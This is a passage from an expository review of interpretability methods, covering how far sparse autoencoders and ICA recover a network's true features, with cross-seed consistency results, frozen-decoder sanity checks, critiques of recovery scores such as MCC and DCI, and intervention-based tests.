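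Agreement between runs shows that the coordinates are right only under several further assumptions. The true latents must be independent and non-Gaussian, the model must reconstruct the data perfectly, and the process that turns latents into data must be smooth and invertible and must nearly preserve distances. Nelson and colleagues illustrate the last condition with a white square that slides across a black image. Each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If the square's size also varies, a step changes more pixels when the square is large, so the process no longer preserves distances exactly. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions about distortion are hard to test. Independence is also doubtful for concepts in text.

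The table shows how closely pairs of trained networks with the same architecture and data agree. It gives the average difference between their representations as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

| Pair of networks | Best reordering | ICA | Best rigid map | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
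| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Fitting the rigid and linear maps requires both networks' representations of the same inputs, whereas ICA works on each network separately. For the masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, ICA achieved 59% of the best rigid map's improvement. For the language models it achieved only 25%, and even the best linear map left an error of 0.131.

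The researchers tested structural identifiability on image data sets with known factors. On Shapes3D, applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder's latents raised a score for how well each latent captures only one factor from 0.34 to 0.79. On MPI3D, which contains photographs of a robot arm, the same step raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.44. The factors in these data sets vary independently, which suits the theory, and the researchers used labels to choose the training settings.

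They also applied ICA to a large model of cell images and used its latents to predict whether an experimenter had altered a given gene. On plates of cells that the predictor hadn't seen, accuracy for the gene MTOR (chance is 0.5) was 0.690 after whitening, 0.705 after ICA and 0.679 after a random rotation. The predictor splits the data on one coordinate at a time, so its accuracy depends on the choice of axes. The ICA axes were somewhat more useful than random ones, but being more useful is a much weaker property than being the true biological factors.

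### How often the same latents return

Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret than agreement, because if two well-trained runs on plentiful data return different latents, the data and the training objective didn't determine them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. With 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same pattern in several layers of three language models, with two data sets and several types of autoencoder. They conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to break down activations, but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

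Other figures look much higher. The TopK dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M, for example, had an average cosine of 0.813 between matched latents. Those dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, and a larger dictionary has room for rarer features, which appear less often in training. The two figures also measure different things. If three of ten matched pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other seven have a cosine of 0.73, the average is 0.81, but only 30% of the pairs pass a threshold of 0.9. Comparing two consistency figures therefore requires knowing the dictionary size, the matching rule and the threshold behind each.

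Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity. But the more stable method needn't be the more accurate one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared the two types on a toy network with 22 well-represented features. With about four latents active per input, TopK found all 22 features in each of three runs, while the L1 autoencoder found 77% on average. The toy network is far simpler than Llama, so this result doesn't establish which method is more accurate there. An L1 penalty rules out some solutions that would otherwise fit equally well, which makes runs more alike even if the true solution is among those ruled out.

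Latents that change between runs may still span the same subspace. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each latent has a similar counterpart in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and for the language model's predictions. Unstable latents had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic model where some features occupied several dimensions, different runs found the same subspace but divided it among latents differently, as we would expect if the data determine the subspace but not the axes within it.

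Keeping only the latents that are stable across runs can still leave blends, because an L0 that is too low favors mixing correlated features in every run.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Good scores are evidence of recovery only if an autoencoder that hasn't recovered the features would score worse. To provide such a comparison, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three restricted versions of each autoencoder:

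- with a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random initial values, and only the encoder learns;
- with a frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn;
- with a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

They used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. The table shows the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160. The probing columns give the accuracy of the best one or five latents, with chance at 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken in Paris.

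| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

To measure interpretability, one language model described each latent based on the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one, compared with 50% for guessing.

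Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores can't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They direct this criticism at the evaluations, not at sparse autoencoders in general. Their argument is strongest when applied to probing with a single latent, where a decoder with random directions scored 0.69 and so kept most of the trained autoencoder's advantage over chance. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any common property.

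The other comparisons are less damaging to the trained autoencoder than they look, because no single restricted version matched it on every score. The version with a soft-frozen decoder nearly tied it in editing and interpretability, while the version with a frozen decoder nearly tied it in probing. Across three seeds and several layers and models, the trained autoencoders had significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better single-latent probing in 21 and better editing in 20.

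The soft-frozen decoder is also far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature of the network, because its remaining component, of length 0.6, can point in any perpendicular direction. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.02. Raising the required cosine to 0.95 lowers the maximum from 0.6 to about 0.31. This change reduced explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so a good editing score doesn't require directions close to the features.

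An edit that does nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages success in changing the chosen fact and success in leaving the others alone. One frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485. The fully trained version scored only 0.527. So the frozen decoder's 0.55 on Gemma is weak evidence that random directions allow precise edits.

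Korznikov and colleagues also generated synthetic activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. The autoencoders had the right number of latents and the right L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none.

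This test has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1. If an encoder scores each latent by its overlap with the activation, 20 active features of strength 1 give the inactive latents random scores with a standard deviation of 0.45. About 40 inactive latents would then score above 1, so even an encoder with the true directions would often choose the wrong latents. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, with 73,728 random directions and 160 active features, the same calculation gives only about five inactive latents with scores above 1.

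An autoencoder can reconstruct less crowded data well and still recover the true features poorly, too. On SynthSAEBench, which has 768 dimensions, a BatchTopK autoencoder with k = 100 explained 89% of the variance, but the true features had an average cosine of 0.49 with their nearest latents. A TopK autoencoder with the same k explained 95% of the variance, and the average cosine was 0.83.

A more careful statistical test of probing doesn't solve the problem. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tests which of the 512 most active latents of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M help predict whether a film review is positive. It compares each latent with a knockoff, an artificial copy that imitates the latent's correlations with the other latents but carries no extra information about the label. A latent passes if it is sufficiently more useful for the prediction than its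 knockoff. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 latents passed.

Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but a latent for place names should also fail a test about sentiment. Passing the test shows only that a latent is associated with the label. A latent that blends sentiment with something else can pass, and so can a latent with a random direction.

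### What the recovery scores assume

With synthetic data, researchers can compare latents with the true factors, but the result depends on which score they use. *Who Guards the Guardians?* reviews 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, of which 25 used the MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. To compute the disentanglement part of DCI, researchers train a predictor for each true factor and measure how much each latent contributes to each prediction. A latent gets 1 if it helps predict only one factor and 0 if it contributes equally to predicting all of them.

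The MCC can be too high when the true factors are correlated. Suppose that two factors have variance 1 and correlation r, and that the learned latents are

ẑ₁ = z₁ + 0.8z₂
ẑ₂ = 0.8z₁ + z₂.

Each latent is a thorough mixture. Its correlation with the factor that it matches best is

(1 + 0.8r)/√(1.64 + 1.6r).

The MCC is 0.78 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.98 when their correlation r is 0.9, although the encoder is the same. It rises because a mixture of two highly correlated factors correlates strongly with each of them. R² is 1 for every r below 1, as it is for any invertible linear mixture.

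The MCC can also be too low when several latents together represent one factor. Let z be an angle spread evenly between −π and π, and let the learned latents be sin z and cos z. The pair determines z exactly, except that −π and π give the same values. But the MCC matches z with only one latent, and z has a correlation of 0.78 with sin z and 0 with cos z. The pair therefore scores 0.78, much lower than the mixture of correlated factors. In the paper's simulations, the MCC was about 0.85 with two latents per factor and fell to about 0.65 with ten. An autoencoder whose latents each cover part of a circle of weekdays would have the same problem.

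| Score | What counts as recovery | When it is too high | When it is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | One latent correlates with each factor | Correlated factors, missing factors, few samples | One factor spread over several latents |
| R² from linear regression | A linear map predicts the factors | Mixed latents, if the goal is individual factors | Latents that are curved functions of factors |
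| DCI disentanglement | Each latent helps predict only one factor | Missing factors, many more latents than factors | Factors that determine one another |

DCI's disentanglement score can rise with dictionary size even when the latents mix the factors just as thoroughly, which matters for sparse autoencoders. When all the latents were linear mixtures of the factors, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten.

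Noise can also get a good MCC, because the score uses only the best match for each factor. In a simulation with half as many latents as samples, random latents scored 0.83. *Who Guards the Guardians?* attributes this to the ratio of latents to samples, but its own approximation suggests that the number of samples matters more. With m random latents and n samples, the best correlation with a factor is about √(2 ln(m)/n). For 4,096 latents, this is 0.20 with 400 samples and 0.02 with 40,000. The approximation gave values that were too low in the small simulations, so it is safer to score a random encoder on the same data, as the paper advises.

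### Testing latents by intervention

Researchers can also change a latent and see what happens to the network's output. Bal did this in a toy network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. He trained two TopK autoencoders with 128 latents each, one with k = 4 and one with k = 13. He counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine between its direction and some latent's direction was at least 0.90.

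For each matched pair, Bal presented the feature alone, set the latent to zero and measured the change in the output (an ablation). He also forced the latent on when the feature was absent (steering). By the cosine criterion, the autoencoder with k = 4 recovered all 22 features, but two of the matched latents never fired when their feature was present. The autoencoder with k = 13 recovered 18, and three of its matched latents never fired. The abstract gives a much higher figure of 77%, but it comes from an earlier run and includes matches below the 0.90 criterion.

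All five failures have the same cause. The toy network represents some pairs of features by opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned one latent for both. A cosine of −0.9998 counts as an excellent match when the sign is ignored, but the encoder outputs no negative values, so the latent fires for only one of the two features. Keeping the sign would have exposed all five failures without an intervention. The MCC also ignores signs, which is harmless for ICA but not for latents that can't be negative.

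Steering still worked on all five. Forcing the latent to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, raised the missing feature's output at least 143 times as much as it changed the others on average. The decoder's direction was therefore useful for changing the feature even though the latent was useless for detecting it, so monitoring a feature and controlling it require different tests.

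The exact counts deserve little weight, because autoencoders with k = 13 recovered only 11% of the 22 features on average in Bal's earlier experiments, compared with 82% (18 of 22) in the later run. Bal also examined a published autoencoder for GPT-2 using 83 concepts, each defined by eight texts that contain it and eight that don't. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine with the concept's estimated direction was at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired. One latent was the nearest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. That latent might represent something the concepts share, or the estimated directions might share an error.

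The results of an intervention depend on which outputs the analyst measures. Suppose one latent adds legal content to a model's text and another makes the text more formal. If the analyst measures legal content and formality separately, steering along a 45-degree mixture of the latents changes both equally, so the mixture looks unspecific. If the analyst instead measures the sum and difference of legal content and formality, the mixture changes only the sum and looks specific, while each true latent changes both measures and looks mixed.

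Interventions can nevertheless provide information that the activations lack. Take two independent Gaussian latents with equal variance, s₁ and s₂, whose axes no sample of activations can reveal, and suppose that a later layer computes

ReLU(s₁ − 1) + ReLU(s₂ − 1).

When an analyst edits the activation, this output stays at zero until s₁ or s₂ exceeds 1. The boundaries of the flat region are perpendicular to the two axes, so the edits determine the axes up to order. If the later layer computed s₁ + s₂ instead, the edits would reveal only the diagonal along which the output grows fastest, leaving s₁ and s₂ undetermined.
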